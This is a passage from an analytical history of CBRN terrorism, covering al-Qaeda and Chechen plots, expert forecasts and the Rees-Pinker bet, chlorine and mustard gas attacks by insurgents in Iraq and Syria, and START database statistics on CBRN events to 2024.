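The best-known cancelled plot was to release poison gas on the New York subway in 2003. The journalist Ron Suskind revealed it in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), and the former CIA director George Tenet gave a similar account the next year. According to both, a cell linked to al-Qaeda in Saudi Arabia had prepared an attack, and Zawahiri stopped it because he had something better in mind.

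American officials never established what Zawahiri meant by "something better". He may have thought that a gas attack with a modest death toll would look feeble after 11 September. He may also have doubted that it would work, and used the phrase to turn down the idea without discouraging the people who proposed it. Both accounts relied heavily on secret intelligence that outsiders cannot check. If they are broadly right, though, New York was spared that year because al-Qaeda wanted to outdo 11 September and so rejected an attack that a less ambitious group might have tried.

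José Padilla, an American convert to Islam, brought al-Qaeda an unrealistic proposal for a nuclear bomb, based on something he had found on the internet. By the US government's own account, al-Qaeda's leaders were sceptical and steered him towards blowing up apartment buildings with natural gas. FBI agents arrested him in Chicago in May 2002, and the attorney general announced that the authorities had disrupted a "dirty bomb" plot. Prosecutors never charged him with such a plot, but a jury convicted him in 2007 of supporting terrorism abroad.

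This behaviour fits Binder's finding that people who gave up a CBRN plot often went on to plan a conventional attack. Al-Qaeda already knew how to use bombs and aircraft, so a commander with few recruits had good reason to prefer those methods. Jihadists' interest in CBRN weapons nevertheless remained high, and the number of plots in START's data peaked in 2005.

### Radiological and nuclear material

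Chechen separatists got further with radioactive material than al-Qaeda did. In November 1995 the commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where his men had buried a package of it in a Moscow park. He chose not to scatter the material. Basayev wanted Russians to watch and to believe that he could do worse, which was closer to what Jenkins had predicted in the 1970s than to anything Aum did. Three years later Chechen security officials reported finding a container of radioactive material attached to a mine near a railway line.

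Evidence of a Chechen search for a nuclear weapon is weaker. Russian officials said that terrorists had twice scouted nuclear warhead storage sites in 2001, and reports after the Moscow theatre siege of 2002 suggested that the hostage-takers had considered seizing a nuclear research institute instead. These claims need caution because Moscow had reasons to present its war in Chechnya as part of the fight against global terrorism. Even if they are all true, nobody got inside the storage sites or the institute.

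Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s. Jamal al-Fadl, a defector, testified in a New York court in 2001 that the seller had wanted $1.5 million, but he never learned whether the deal went through or whether the material was real. The market was full of swindlers, and al-Qaeda was probably dealing with some of them.

In August 2001 bin Laden and Zawahiri met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, in Afghanistan. The scientists had worked with reactors and nuclear materials but had not designed bombs. Mahmood reportedly told his hosts that the main obstacle would be obtaining the nuclear material, which governments guard closely. Pakistan detained both men that autumn under American pressure. The meeting alarmed American officials because it combined intent with a little expertise, but there is no public evidence that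 al-Qaeda ever held material usable in a nuclear weapon.

### Iraq and Resolution 1540

After the letters, the fear that a hostile government might arm terrorists became part of the argument for invading Iraq. President George W. Bush said in October 2002 that Saddam Hussein could decide on any day to give terrorists a chemical or biological weapon. On the same day, CIA director George Tenet wrote to Senator Bob Graham that Iraq appeared, for now, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. The CIA thought Saddam would become much more likely to help terrorists if he concluded that he could no longer prevent an American attack, which implied that an invasion could bring about the danger Bush cited as a reason for it.

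Colin Powell, the secretary of state, made the argument to the UN Security Council in February 2003. He held up a small vial and reminded the Council that a letter containing anthrax had shut down the Senate. He also described a poisons network running from a camp in northern Iraq to cells in Europe, including one in Britain. British police had raided a London flat the month before and announced they had found traces of ricin. Government scientists soon established that there was no ricin, but the public learned this only in 2005. That year a jury convicted one man of a conspiracy involving poisons and explosives, and other defendants went free.

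Powell also claimed that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in chemical and biological weapons. This claim came from a prisoner, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who made it in Egyptian custody and withdrew it in 2004, saying he had invented it to escape mistreatment. American inspectors found no stockpiles in Iraq after the invasion, and the 9/11 Commission found no working partnership between Saddam and al-Qaeda. Militants at the camp in the north had experimented with poisons, but the camp was in an area Saddam did not control.

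The more lasting response was a legal one, Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. It binds every UN member, whereas earlier treaties bound only the countries that joined them and mainly concerned what governments themselves could possess. Early that year, the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network had shown how much nuclear technology could move through countries with weak export laws. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

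The resolution covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. It does not name radiological weapons. It imposed three main duties on governments:

- They must not help non-state actors to obtain or use these weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, transport or use them, or to finance such efforts.
- They must account for and guard related materials, and control their borders and exports.

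The Council also asked each government to report on its progress within six months. It set up a committee to review the reports but set no automatic penalty for non-compliance, and many governments were slow to act. Some objected that the Council's 15 members were in effect legislating for every other country. The resolution's effect on the number of attacks cannot be measured, because databases do not record smuggling that customs controls deterred.

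### Forecasts with dates attached

Many warnings of the period were too vague to be proved wrong, but three had deadlines. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published a survey of 85 specialists in security and non-proliferation. On average they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at about 29 percent, of a radiological attack at about 40 percent, and of major biological and chemical attacks at a little over 30 percent each. Lugar's report put the combined risk at up to 70 percent.

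By 2015 there had been no nuclear attack, no major biological attack and no dirty bomb that contaminated a city. The chemical forecast is harder to score. *Non-State actors' pursuit of CBRN weapons* cites a UN investigation that confirmed sarin was used on a relatively large scale outside Damascus in August 2013. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, so the attack counts only if the question included attacks by governments. The experts were most wrong about radiological weapons, which they had thought the most likely. Radioactive material is far easier to obtain than a nuclear weapon, so they may have overestimated terrorists' interest in a dirty bomb more than their ability to build one.

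In December 2008 a commission created by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commission warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No attack of the kind the commission plainly meant took place by then. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 would count only under the broad definition of such a weapon in American criminal law.

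The commission had said that the attack would probably happen unless the world acted decisively and urgently. Graham and Talent evidently did not think the world had done so by January 2010, when they gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. Four more years passed without the attack, which weakens the argument that the warning worked.

*Non-State actors' pursuit of CBRN weapons* (2016) made a calmer forecast. It predicted that future attacks would most likely be crude, use chemical or radiological materials, and be "more disruptive than destructive". The forecast has held up better on chemical weapons than on radiological ones, though much more of the record was available by 2016 than when Lugar's experts made their predictions.

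### The bet on a biological disaster

The third dated forecast was a wager by Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period beginning no later than 31 December 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017. Ridley, in *Wuhan wager*, quotes Rees's reasoning that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people, including "individual weirdos" like those who write computer viruses, would be able to cause a biological catastrophe.

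Pinker argued from base rates. He wrote that an extreme kind of event that has never happened is unlikely to begin with, and that few people want senseless destruction. The successful past attacks he named were the anthrax letters and a 1984 food poisoning in Oregon, in which members of the Rajneeshee cult sickened 751 people and killed nobody.

Then COVID-19 killed far more than a million people, and the bet came to depend on the virus's origin. Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker had won if it passed naturally from an animal to a person. Rees (2021) asked in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* whether it was time to settle the bet. According to Ridley, the two men agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two of 11 listed public health agencies had judged a laboratory leak more likely than not by the end of 2024. None had done so when Ridley was writing in December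 2024.

The rule was a better way to settle the bet than to establish whether the Covid virus had leaked from a lab. Ridley, who believes it did, complained that most of the agencies had avoided taking a position. Pinker (2024), in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, agreed that winning would not resolve the scientific dispute. He had told Ridley he put the chance of a leak at 60 percent, so he expected to win the bet even though he thought he probably deserved to lose it. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak.

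The dispute continues. An expert group convened by the WHO (2025) reported that it had not received much of the information it needed, and the organisation's director-general said all hypotheses remained open. In Nature's *COVID's origins* (2026), 23 of the group's original members said that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) takes the opposite view. A recent poll of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, still favoured a natural origin about as strongly as two years earlier, according to *Open Thread 446*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author had bet on that result.

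The answer hardly matters for assessing the risk of terrorism. Rees's wager covered both accidents and terrorism, which are very different risks, and a leak would confirm only his fear of accidents. It would show how much harm a pathogen can do once it spreads, which nobody seriously doubted, but not that a terrorist or an "individual weirdo" could make or obtain one.

### What a missed forecast of a rare event can show

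A forecaster who gives an event a 29 percent chance also gives a 71 percent chance that it won't happen, so its absence is only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose one expert gives a nuclear attack a 29 percent chance over ten years, another gives it 3 percent, and an observer trusts them equally. Ten years without an attack were 71 percent likely on the first view and 97 percent likely on the second. The observer should now put about 42 percent of their trust in the first expert and 58 percent in the second, a modest change. A forecast of "more likely than not" would lower trust more. If the first expert had said 50 percent and the second 5 percent, the observer's trust in the first would fall from 50 percent to about 34 percent.

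Several forecasts that erred in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but weaker than they would be if the forecasts were independent. Lugar's experts and the Graham–Talent commission relied on the same beliefs about al-Qaeda's ambitions and the spread of technology, so if those beliefs were wrong, their forecasts would fail together. The errors are good evidence that specialists in the 2000s overestimated the danger over the next five or ten years, but much weaker evidence about a later period in which capability or intent has changed.

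Better forecasters might not solve the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared subject experts with superforecasters on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that they did about equally well overall. Near-term questions like these can be scored within a few years, but an estimate that some catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening this decade cannot be checked the same way, because the decade would very probably pass without one even if the true chance were 5 percent.

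A long record without attacks is also limited evidence. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since 1945. Even if the chance of an attack had been nearly 4 percent every year, the world would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all 81 years without one. At that rate, the risk over ten years would be about 31 percent, slightly above the average estimate in Lugar's survey. The absence of attacks cannot rule out a rate that high, though it is the pessimistic end of what the record allows and not a sensible best guess. The stronger reasons to expect a lower figure are how hard nuclear material is to get and how little progress al-Qaeda and the Chechens made.

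## 2006 to 2017: chemical attacks by insurgents in Iraq and Syria

Armed groups at war, above all in Iraq, carried out most of the chemical attacks in this period, whereas forecasters in the 2000s had worried mostly about a small, secret cell attacking a Western city. An insurgent group, which fights a government for territory or power, often has more people, money and room to work than a terrorist cell. It also has enemies to attack every day, so it may find a use for a weapon too weak to interest someone planning an attack larger than those of 11 September.

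The Iraqi campaigns grew out of the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*, written by the Middle East analyst Columb Strack for the Combating Terrorism Center, traces its history. Zarqawi was interested in chemical weapons as early as 1999, and his followers experimented with poisons in Afghanistan and later at the camp in northern Iraq that Powell described to the Security Council. In April 2004 Jordan announced that it had stopped the network from attacking Jordanian intelligence headquarters with truck bombs and industrial chemicals. Zarqawi then pledged allegiance to bin Laden, and his group became al-Qaeda in Iraq. An American air strike killed him in 2006, a few months before the group's first known chlorine bombing.

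Iraq also still had many chemical shells left over from Saddam Hussein's arsenal. Johnston lists three roadside bombings between 2004 and 2007 that used such shells and injured two American soldiers each. The CIA reportedly bought about 400 of these munitions in 2005 and 2006 to get them off the black market.

### Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs

On 21 October 2006 a car bomb carrying chlorine injured three policemen and a civilian in Ramadi, west of Baghdad. According to Arms Control Law's *Chlorine* (2014), the press seems not to have reported the chlorine until the following June, and no one linked the bombing to al-Qaeda before then. By that time the group had set off chlorine bombs in several cities, hitting homes, markets and police.

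Nobody has an exact count of the attacks. Johnston lists 15 up to June 2007. Binder, Jillian Quigley and Herbert Tinsley of START put the number at about 20 in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*. UN weapons inspectors had counted at least 10 by 1 June 2007, according to NTI's *Industrial Chemicals as Weapons*. In March 2007, a single incident exposed as many as 300 civilians, and on 3 June another attack sickened 65 American service members at their base.

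Johnston counts 115 dead and 854 injured, and attributes most of the deaths to the explosions and most of the injuries to the chlorine. OODA Loop, a security news site, had made the same judgement earlier in 2007, when the toll stood at 32. A large car bomb immediately kills the people closest to it. Survivors further away can usually see and smell the chlorine and try to escape it. Most of those who breathed it had burning eyes, coughing and nausea but lived. Strack concludes that the chlorine made the bombs no deadlier than explosives alone would have been.

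The 115 deaths equal about a fifth of the 546 that START attributes to CBRN agents worldwide since 1990, so counting them all as chemical deaths would make chlorine look much more lethal than it was.

There are several explanations for why the campaign stopped in mid-2007. Strack says that the use of chlorine made American forces determined to find the people responsible, and that the attacks ended after those forces arrested a leader, believed to be Umar Wahdallah Dod al-Zangana. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley suggest that the bombers may have run short of chlorine, because the Iraqi government appears to have suspended shipments. If so, the suspension did Iraqis serious harm, because water plants also needed chlorine and a cholera epidemic had infected 7,000 people by September.

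The same paper also cites the "Awakening", in which Sunni tribes in Anbar province turned against al-Qaeda just as the United States was sending more troops. This is probably the most important explanation. Nine of Johnston's 15 attacks took place in Ramadi and Fallujah, Anbar's two main cities, and the group could hardly have continued them after losing the province, regardless of who had been arrested. Many of the people it gassed were Sunnis, whom it claimed to defend. Jenkins had argued in the 1970s that mass killing would lose a group its supporters. Al-Qaeda in Iraq did lose many of its own, though its ordinary bombings and harsh rule surely did more to alienate them than the chlorine did.

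### What the Islamic State gained from holding territory

In June 2014, the Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and declared a caliphate across parts of Iraq and Syria. Its leaders had inherited the ambition to make chemical weapons. Strack argues that they could now pursue it because they had secure territory, laboratories and captured stocks of industrial chemicals.

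Much of what is known about the programme comes from UNITAD, a team that the UN Security Council set up in 2017 to gather evidence of the group's crimes in Iraq. According to UNITAD's *ISIL (Da'esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, the group took over the University of Mosul and used its laboratories and equipment for weapons work. The committee in charge of all the group's arms production had a budget of more than $1 million a month, plus funds for raw materials, UNITAD officials said in UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. Payroll records listed over 1,000 fighters in weapons production, and hundreds of people worked on the chemical programme. The group advertised for scientists and drew recruits from Belgium, Britain, France and the United States. WaterISAC's *How the Islamic State Developed Chemical Weapons* (2019) describes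 an interview with an Iraqi scientist whom the group had forced to work for it.

The Islamic State kept paperwork like that of a government ministry. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, obtained many of the group's internal records. OPCW (2024) describes how the military department asked for money, an executive committee approved the request in writing, and the treasury paid. Aum had shut down its laboratories whenever it feared a police raid, but the Islamic State controlled the police in Mosul and had no such raids to fear.

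The results were modest for an organisation with these advantages. UNITAD found that the group developed at least eight toxic substances, tested some on prisoners, and turned two into weapons. The two it used most were chlorine and mustard gas, which armies had used in the First World War. The group explored anthrax, but UNITAD found no evidence that it used any biological agent in an attack. There is also no public evidence that it made a nerve agent, which Aum had done 20 years earlier with fewer people and no territory.

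Several of the Islamic State's specialists had reportedly worked in Saddam's chemical programme. Strack thinks commentators sometimes exaggerate these specialists' importance, since nobody has confirmed that any of them held a senior post and the quality of the weapons suggests they didn't. Even so, the group was the first non-state actor to make a banned warfare agent and fire it in shells and rockets.

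### The attacks that investigators attributed to the group

The two sides in the Syrian war accused each other of using gas, so independent attribution is especially valuable. A joint UN–OPCW mechanism blamed the Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks in northern Syria, at Marea on 21 August 2015 and at Umm Hawsh in September 2016. A child died after the Marea attack. Two women were exposed at Umm Hawsh, according to UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017). The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four other chemical attacks, according to a table published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

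OPCW later attributed another attack on Marea, on 1 September 2015, to the Islamic State. The group had surrounded the town on three sides, and all but about 1,000 of its 20,000 inhabitants had fled. That morning it fired shells into the town, at least six of which contained mustard gas. OPCW identified 11 people with symptoms. The chemistry of the gas matched neither Syrian nor old Iraqi government stocks, and investigators found no credible sign that any other rebel group nearby could have made it. They could not establish which commander gave the order.

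The worst attack came on 8 March 2016 at Taza Khurmatu, a mainly Shia Turkmen town in northern Iraq. The Islamic State fired 42 projectiles at the town, at least 27 of which contained mustard gas. Two children died. UNITAD found that the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, had personally ordered the attack to cause as many casualties as possible. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers intended genocide against the Shia Turkmen, although no court has ruled on the question.

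The number of injured at Taza is much less certain than the number of dead. The Media Line, a news agency, cites UN investigators as saying that more than 6,000 residents received treatment within days. Johnston gives 600 injured. START counts at least 5,845 CBRN injuries in all attacks worldwide since 1990, including those in Tokyo, so it must have used a far lower figure for Taza than the UN investigators did. As in Tokyo, many people who sought care may have had slight exposure or none. But mustard gas can do lasting harm, and an Iraqi judge investigating the attack said that survivors had suffered chronic illness and psychological trauma.

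Estimates of the total number of attacks range from 13 to 76. UNITAD, which covered only Iraq, documented Taza and at least 12 other likely attacks, and had unconfirmed reports of 35 more. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley accepted 37 as possible in Iraq and Syria together. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), which relies on START's data, gives 31. Strack's figure of at least 76 comes from local news and social media, and he warns that many of the incidents lack independent verification, so it is best read as a count of allegations. It still helps show when and where the attacks rose and fell, provided the quality of reporting did not change too much from year to year.

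Investigators are unlikely to settle the number now. UNITAD's mandate ended in September 2024. Its head had told the Security Council that the team would have to leave some lines of inquiry unfinished (UN News, 2023).

### The loss of Mosul

In Strack's data, attacks in the first year used industrial chemicals, mainly chlorine. Mustard gas first appeared in July 2015, and attacks peaked at eight in April 2016. American special forces had captured one of the programme's leading figures, Suleiman Daoud al-Bakkar, in February 2016, and what he told interrogators led to air strikes on the people and buildings involved.

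Iraqi forces cut Mosul off from the rest of Islamic State's caliphate in late 2016. The group had carried out 13 recorded chemical attacks in Syria over the previous six months, but its last recorded attack there was on 8 January 2017. Of the 12 attacks recorded in Iraq in 2017, 11 were in Mosul, including one in April in which a chlorine rocket injured several soldiers (Los Angeles Times, 2017). Strack found no attacks from the fall of the city up to October, even though the group was fighting for its survival in Raqqa, its Syrian capital.

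This pattern is good evidence that production depended on Mosul. If the group had built a second site in Syria, it would have had strong reason to use it in those months. American officials said in May 2017 that the group was assembling a new chemical weapons cell near the Syrian–Iraqi border, but nothing had come of this by the time Strack wrote. The experts may have escaped with their knowledge, but they apparently could not do much with it without the city's laboratories, supplies and protection.

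### What the attacks achieved

The chemical attacks gained the Islamic State little on the battlefield, and it never captured Marea. Strack judges that its chemical weapons were no more lethal than ordinary mortars and artillery, and that their main effect was to frighten and harass. In Mosul, chemical attacks could slow an advance because soldiers had to stop and protect themselves. In early 2017 the group began dropping small bombs from commercial drones, which also forced troops to take cover. The drones were cheaper than chemical weapons and did not require scarce specialists, whom the Americans were trying to kill.

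Iraqis feared chemical attacks and remembered Halabja, where Saddam's forces had killed thousands of Kurds with gas in 1988. Some Iraqi politicians denied that the Islamic State had chemical weapons, probably to prevent panic. The group's attack on Taza was meant to harm civilians, so it should be judged by casualties rather than by ground gained or lost. Baghdadi wanted to cause as many casualties as possible, and the attack injured many people but killed few.

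Oddly, the group didn't boast about its chemical weapons. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley examined more than 80 issues of its magazines and weekly newspaper, and found no mention of chemical weapons in those published around the time of 16 chemical incidents. The same publications celebrated minor skirmishes and advertised the drones. They suspected that the leadership was unenthusiastic about the programme, which may have been the pet project of a few members.

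Documents that emerged later make this harder to believe. Besides the order to attack Taza, the OPCW found a 2015 publication by the group that permitted the use of any weapon, including nuclear and biological ones, even if it killed children. It also found a July 2016 letter from the executive committee offering ten silver coins for using chemical weapons. The leadership evidently wanted its forces to use them. The bonus may also mean that field commanders were less keen, since armies don't normally have to pay soldiers extra to use a weapon that works.

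### Insurgents and terrorists

START's data suggest that chemical weapons have been used in insurgencies far more often than the term "CBRN terrorism" implies. Binder calculates that at least 122 of the 284 attacks since 1990, or 43 percent, took place during an active insurgency, in places including Cambodia, Colombia and Sri Lanka as well as Iraq and Syria. The Islamic State, with 31, comes first in the National Academies' list of the organisations with the most chemical attacks. The Uyghur organisation that China blamed for the doubtful cases of 1998 has 21, the Taliban 17, Aum 16, and the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communist movement, 15.

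Binder argues that researchers have for decades wrongly treated insurgent and terrorist use of unconventional weapons as one category. A large insurgent group can set up workshops, keep a staff together and try again after a failure, which a cell hiding in a hostile city can seldom do. It may also use gas mainly for tactical reasons, such as clearing a trench or slowing an advance. On this view, little can be inferred from an insurgent attack about what a few plotters in London or New York could manage. Binder adds that insurgents have shown very little serious interest in biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so their record is almost entirely chemical.

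The distinction is sound, but the 43 percent figure measures it imprecisely because it counts attacks by place and date, regardless of target. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's market bombings therefore count as insurgent attacks, even though Binder and his colleagues call them an explicit campaign of chemical terrorism. The Taza attack is also hard to classify, because it targeted civilians with weapons that only a group holding territory could have made. For estimating capability, what the attackers controlled is a more useful guide than whom they attacked.

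The Islamic State's record abroad supports Binder's argument. START researchers surveyed 77 international attacks and plots linked to the group between May 2014 and January 2017 and found no chemical bombs. A possible exception is a chlorine device that police discovered in a Jakarta shopping centre in 2015, which may have been connected to the group. The group's clearest attempt to pass on its chemical weapons expertise was a plot that Australian police stopped in Sydney in July 2017. Although thousands of foreigners had joined the group and it was eager to attack Europe, its members there used guns, knives, vehicles and ordinary explosives.

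### The Afghan school cases

Some of the insurgent attacks in the record may never have happened. From 2009, and in large numbers from 2010, pupils at Afghan girls' schools fell ill together with fainting, vomiting and headaches, often after noticing a strange smell. Many Afghans blamed the Taliban, who opposed girls' education and denied responsibility. Johnston lists 20 gas attacks on schools in 2010 and 23 poisonings in 2012 and 2013, some through drinking water, with 2,624 people injured in all. He lists the agent as pesticides, followed by a question mark. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a review published in 2025, gives almost the same total and treats the cases as coordinated poisonings by insurgents.

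The main alternative is mass psychogenic illness, in which real symptoms spread through a group under stress without any poison or infection. The World Health Organization adopted this explanation in 2012, after finding no conclusive evidence of poisoning. It fits the pattern of cases, since most of the patients were schoolgirls who saw their classmates collapse, they generally recovered quickly, and none of the 2,624 people on Johnston's list died. By contrast, he lists nine poisonings of food at Afghan police posts and academies in 2012 and 2013 that killed 53 people and injured 40. The girls also had good reason to be afraid, because the 2008 acid attack in Kandahar was real.

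Some evidence supports poisoning. An Afghan health ministry spokesman said in August 2010 that blood tests had found organophosphates, a class of chemicals that includes many pesticides. But people in farming areas may have traces of these in their blood anyway, so the result means little without a comparison with healthy pupils. In 2012 the Afghan intelligence service announced arrests and broadcast confessions, but the UN had documented torture in its detention centres the year before.

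Mass psychogenic illness better explains most of the outbreaks, though some could have been real poisonings. This doubt affects START's figures, since nine of the 12 attacks it records worldwide for 2010 were in Afghanistan, and the timing suggests that they include school cases. Binder's finding about insurgencies still stands. Even if START removed all 19 of its Afghan attacks, including any genuine ones, the share of recorded attacks that took place amid an insurgency would fall from 43 percent to 39 percent at the lowest.

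## The record in numbers

START's total has grown with each edition, partly because its researchers keep finding old cases. POICN held 517 events up to 2017, and someone used an agent in 224 of them. *CBRN Terrorism* lists at least 558. Tin, Cheng and colleagues, specialists in disaster medicine, found 565 in the successor database up to 2020 for their 2023 study, *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*. Binder's January 2025 update has 593, of which 284 were attacks.

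START has recorded no more than ten events in any year since 2017, so events from 2018 to 2020 can account for at most 30 of the 48 by which Tin's total exceeds POICN's. If POICN did run to the end of 2017, the other 18 or more are older cases that START added later. Binder's team searched again as far back as January 2000, because some events become public only years later. The increase from 224 to 284 is also partly due to a difference in definitions, since the larger figure includes attempts to use an agent as well as actual use. Collection for the 2025 update stopped in June 2024, so these counts exclude the past two and a half years.

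### Rise and decline

CBRN events became much more frequent in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000. START recorded unusually many in 2005 and from 2014 to 2017, and unusually few in 2006. The total for 1998 is also high, but only because of the 22 doubtful Chinese cases.

Attacks and plots followed different patterns over time. Attacks came in bursts, each tied to one conflict or group: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, a smaller burst in Afghanistan in 2010, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. Plots that stopped short of attempted use changed more gradually. They increased fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005, dropped sharply, and then recovered twice, from 2008 to 2012 and from 2015 to 2020.

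Binder links the second recovery, which includes 36 known plots, to the Islamic State's efforts to strike abroad. The recovery began and ended one to two years later than the group's own chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria. He also thinks the rises and falls in plots follow changes in law enforcement. If so, the number of plots is an unreliable measure of intent, because more policing uncovers more plots at first and may then discourage people from starting new ones.

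A few groups were responsible for roughly half of the 284 attacks. The five at the top of the National Academies' list, which draws on START's data, carried out 100, al-Qaeda in Iraq about 20 with chlorine bombs, and anti-abortion activists another 22. The yearly number of attacks therefore depends heavily on whether one of a handful of groups is running a campaign, and is a much weaker guide to how many groups are interested in these weapons.

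### Weapons

Chemical agents were involved in 76.9 percent of the events START recorded and 83.5 percent of the attacks. Only 28 attacks involved a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins rather than living organisms. The last radiological attack was in 2009.

Ackerman and Jacome's *WMD Terrorism* (2018) breaks down the events in the edition of POICN that ended in 2016 by agent. The table compares this breakdown with the two later editions. Binder gives most of his figures as percentages, so the numbers derived from them are approximate. An event that involved two kinds of agent counts under both.

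| Agent | Events to 2016 (Ackerman and Jacome) | Events to 2020 (Tin and colleagues) | Events to 2024 (Binder) | Attacks to 2024 (Binder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 400 | 434 | 456 | 237 |
| Biological | 107 | 123 | 132 | 28 |
| Radiological | 55 | 57 | 57 | 5 to 10 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The figure for radiological attacks is a range because Binder's report puts them at 1.7 percent of "all events" in a passage about attacks, so it is unclear whether the percentage is of all events or only of attacks.

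Between the 2016 and 2024 editions, the nuclear total did not change and the radiological total rose by about two, even though START was adding older cases as well as new ones. By this measure, known attempts to obtain nuclear or radioactive material had almost stopped by the time the Islamic State was at its strongest. The chemical and biological totals kept rising.

About half of the chemical events reached attempted use, compared with about a fifth of the biological ones.

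Tin and colleagues also counted events by substance. In 157 of their 434 chemical events, START listed the agent only as an unknown poison or an unknown chemical. Sarin appears in 20 events, mustard gas in 18 and the nerve agent VX in 14. START records the agent that plotters wanted, so these counts include some plotters who never had any. Of the 123 biological events, 51 involved ricin, 18 anthrax and four sewage.

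### Countries

START found events in 65 countries, but the ten in the table account for more than two-thirds of the total. Binder lists attacks only for the ten countries with the most attacks, so the attack figures for the United Kingdom, Israel and India are upper limits.

| Country | Events | Attacks | Attacks as a share of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 125 | 49 | 39% |
| Iraq | 52 | 42 | 81% |
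| Russia | 50 | 13 | 26% |
| Japan | 40 | 27 | 68% |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 9 or fewer | 29% or less |
| Afghanistan | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| China | 24 | 23 | 96% |
| Israel | 22 | 9 or fewer | 41% or less |
| Cambodia | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| India | 18 | 9 or fewer | 50% or less |

Most recorded events in Iraq, Afghanistan and Cambodia were attacks, while most in Britain, Russia and the United States were plots or attempts to acquire something. Part of this difference must be real, because an insurgent group at war can act on a plan more easily than a cell in Birmingham. But reporting probably exaggerates it. American prosecutors make plots public in indictments. Reporters in a war zone may hear about a gas attack from its victims, but they seldom learn of a plan that the group dropped, so Iraq may have had many chemical plots that nobody outside the groups heard of.

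The American total should also exclude the 22 anti-abortion attacks, most of them with a foul-smelling chemical, when it is used to measure how often someone in America has tried to kill people with a CBRN weapon. Binder does not say where these attacks took place, but if all 22 were in the United States, they make up 45 percent of its 49 attacks. Without them, the country would have 27, the same as Japan and well below Iraq. Tin counts 26 events involving this type of chemical, more than the number involving sarin.

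Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, counted 88 American events up to 2013: 47 attacks, six cases in which someone possessed an agent without using it, and 35 plots or failed attempts to get one. By 2024 the total had risen by 37 but the number of attacks by only two, so nearly all of the net growth was in cases that never reached an attack. The comparison is rough because START revised its categories and removed some cases in the meantime.

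### Ideologies and types of actor

Islamist groups and individuals account for a third of all events but only a quarter of the attacks.

| Ideology | Events | Attacks | Attacks as a share of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Criminal, possibly ideological | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
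| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Animal rights | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| All others | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The last column shows how often a recorded plan got as far as an attempt. Binder labels it "success", which is misleading because he counts failed attempts as attacks. Aum's botulinum sprayings, for example, would count as successes even though they hurt nobody.

Some of the differences reflect particular groups more than ideologies. The National Academies attribute 15 attacks to the Khmer Rouge, and START records nine in Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas used gas against the security forces. Those two conflicts could account for most of the left-wing attacks. Far-right plotters in Europe and America were not fighting a comparable war, and only two of their 22 events reached an attempt. The high share for unknown perpetrators probably reflects how cases come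 to light. A poisoner can remain anonymous, but when the police stop a plot they usually arrest someone and learn the motive.

The mix of perpetrators also changed. Ackerman and Jacome attributed 31 percent of events between 1990 and 2016 to religious extremists, but 71 percent of those from 2012 onwards, when the Islamic State was active. Percentages for the whole period therefore don't describe the 1990s or the 2010s very well.

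Formal organisations were behind 64.4 percent of the events, individuals behind 14.2 percent, and small independent cells, usually of two to nine people, behind 7.8 percent. In the remaining cases, START could not tell which type of perpetrator was responsible.

In START's companion database of perpetrators, a higher share acted alone (184 of 541 people, or 34 percent) because the database includes criminals. Of those 184, 136 had a criminal motive. Among people without a criminal motive, only 13 percent acted alone, close to the figure for events. Most people who act alone with CBRN weapons are pursuing a grudge or money rather than a cause.

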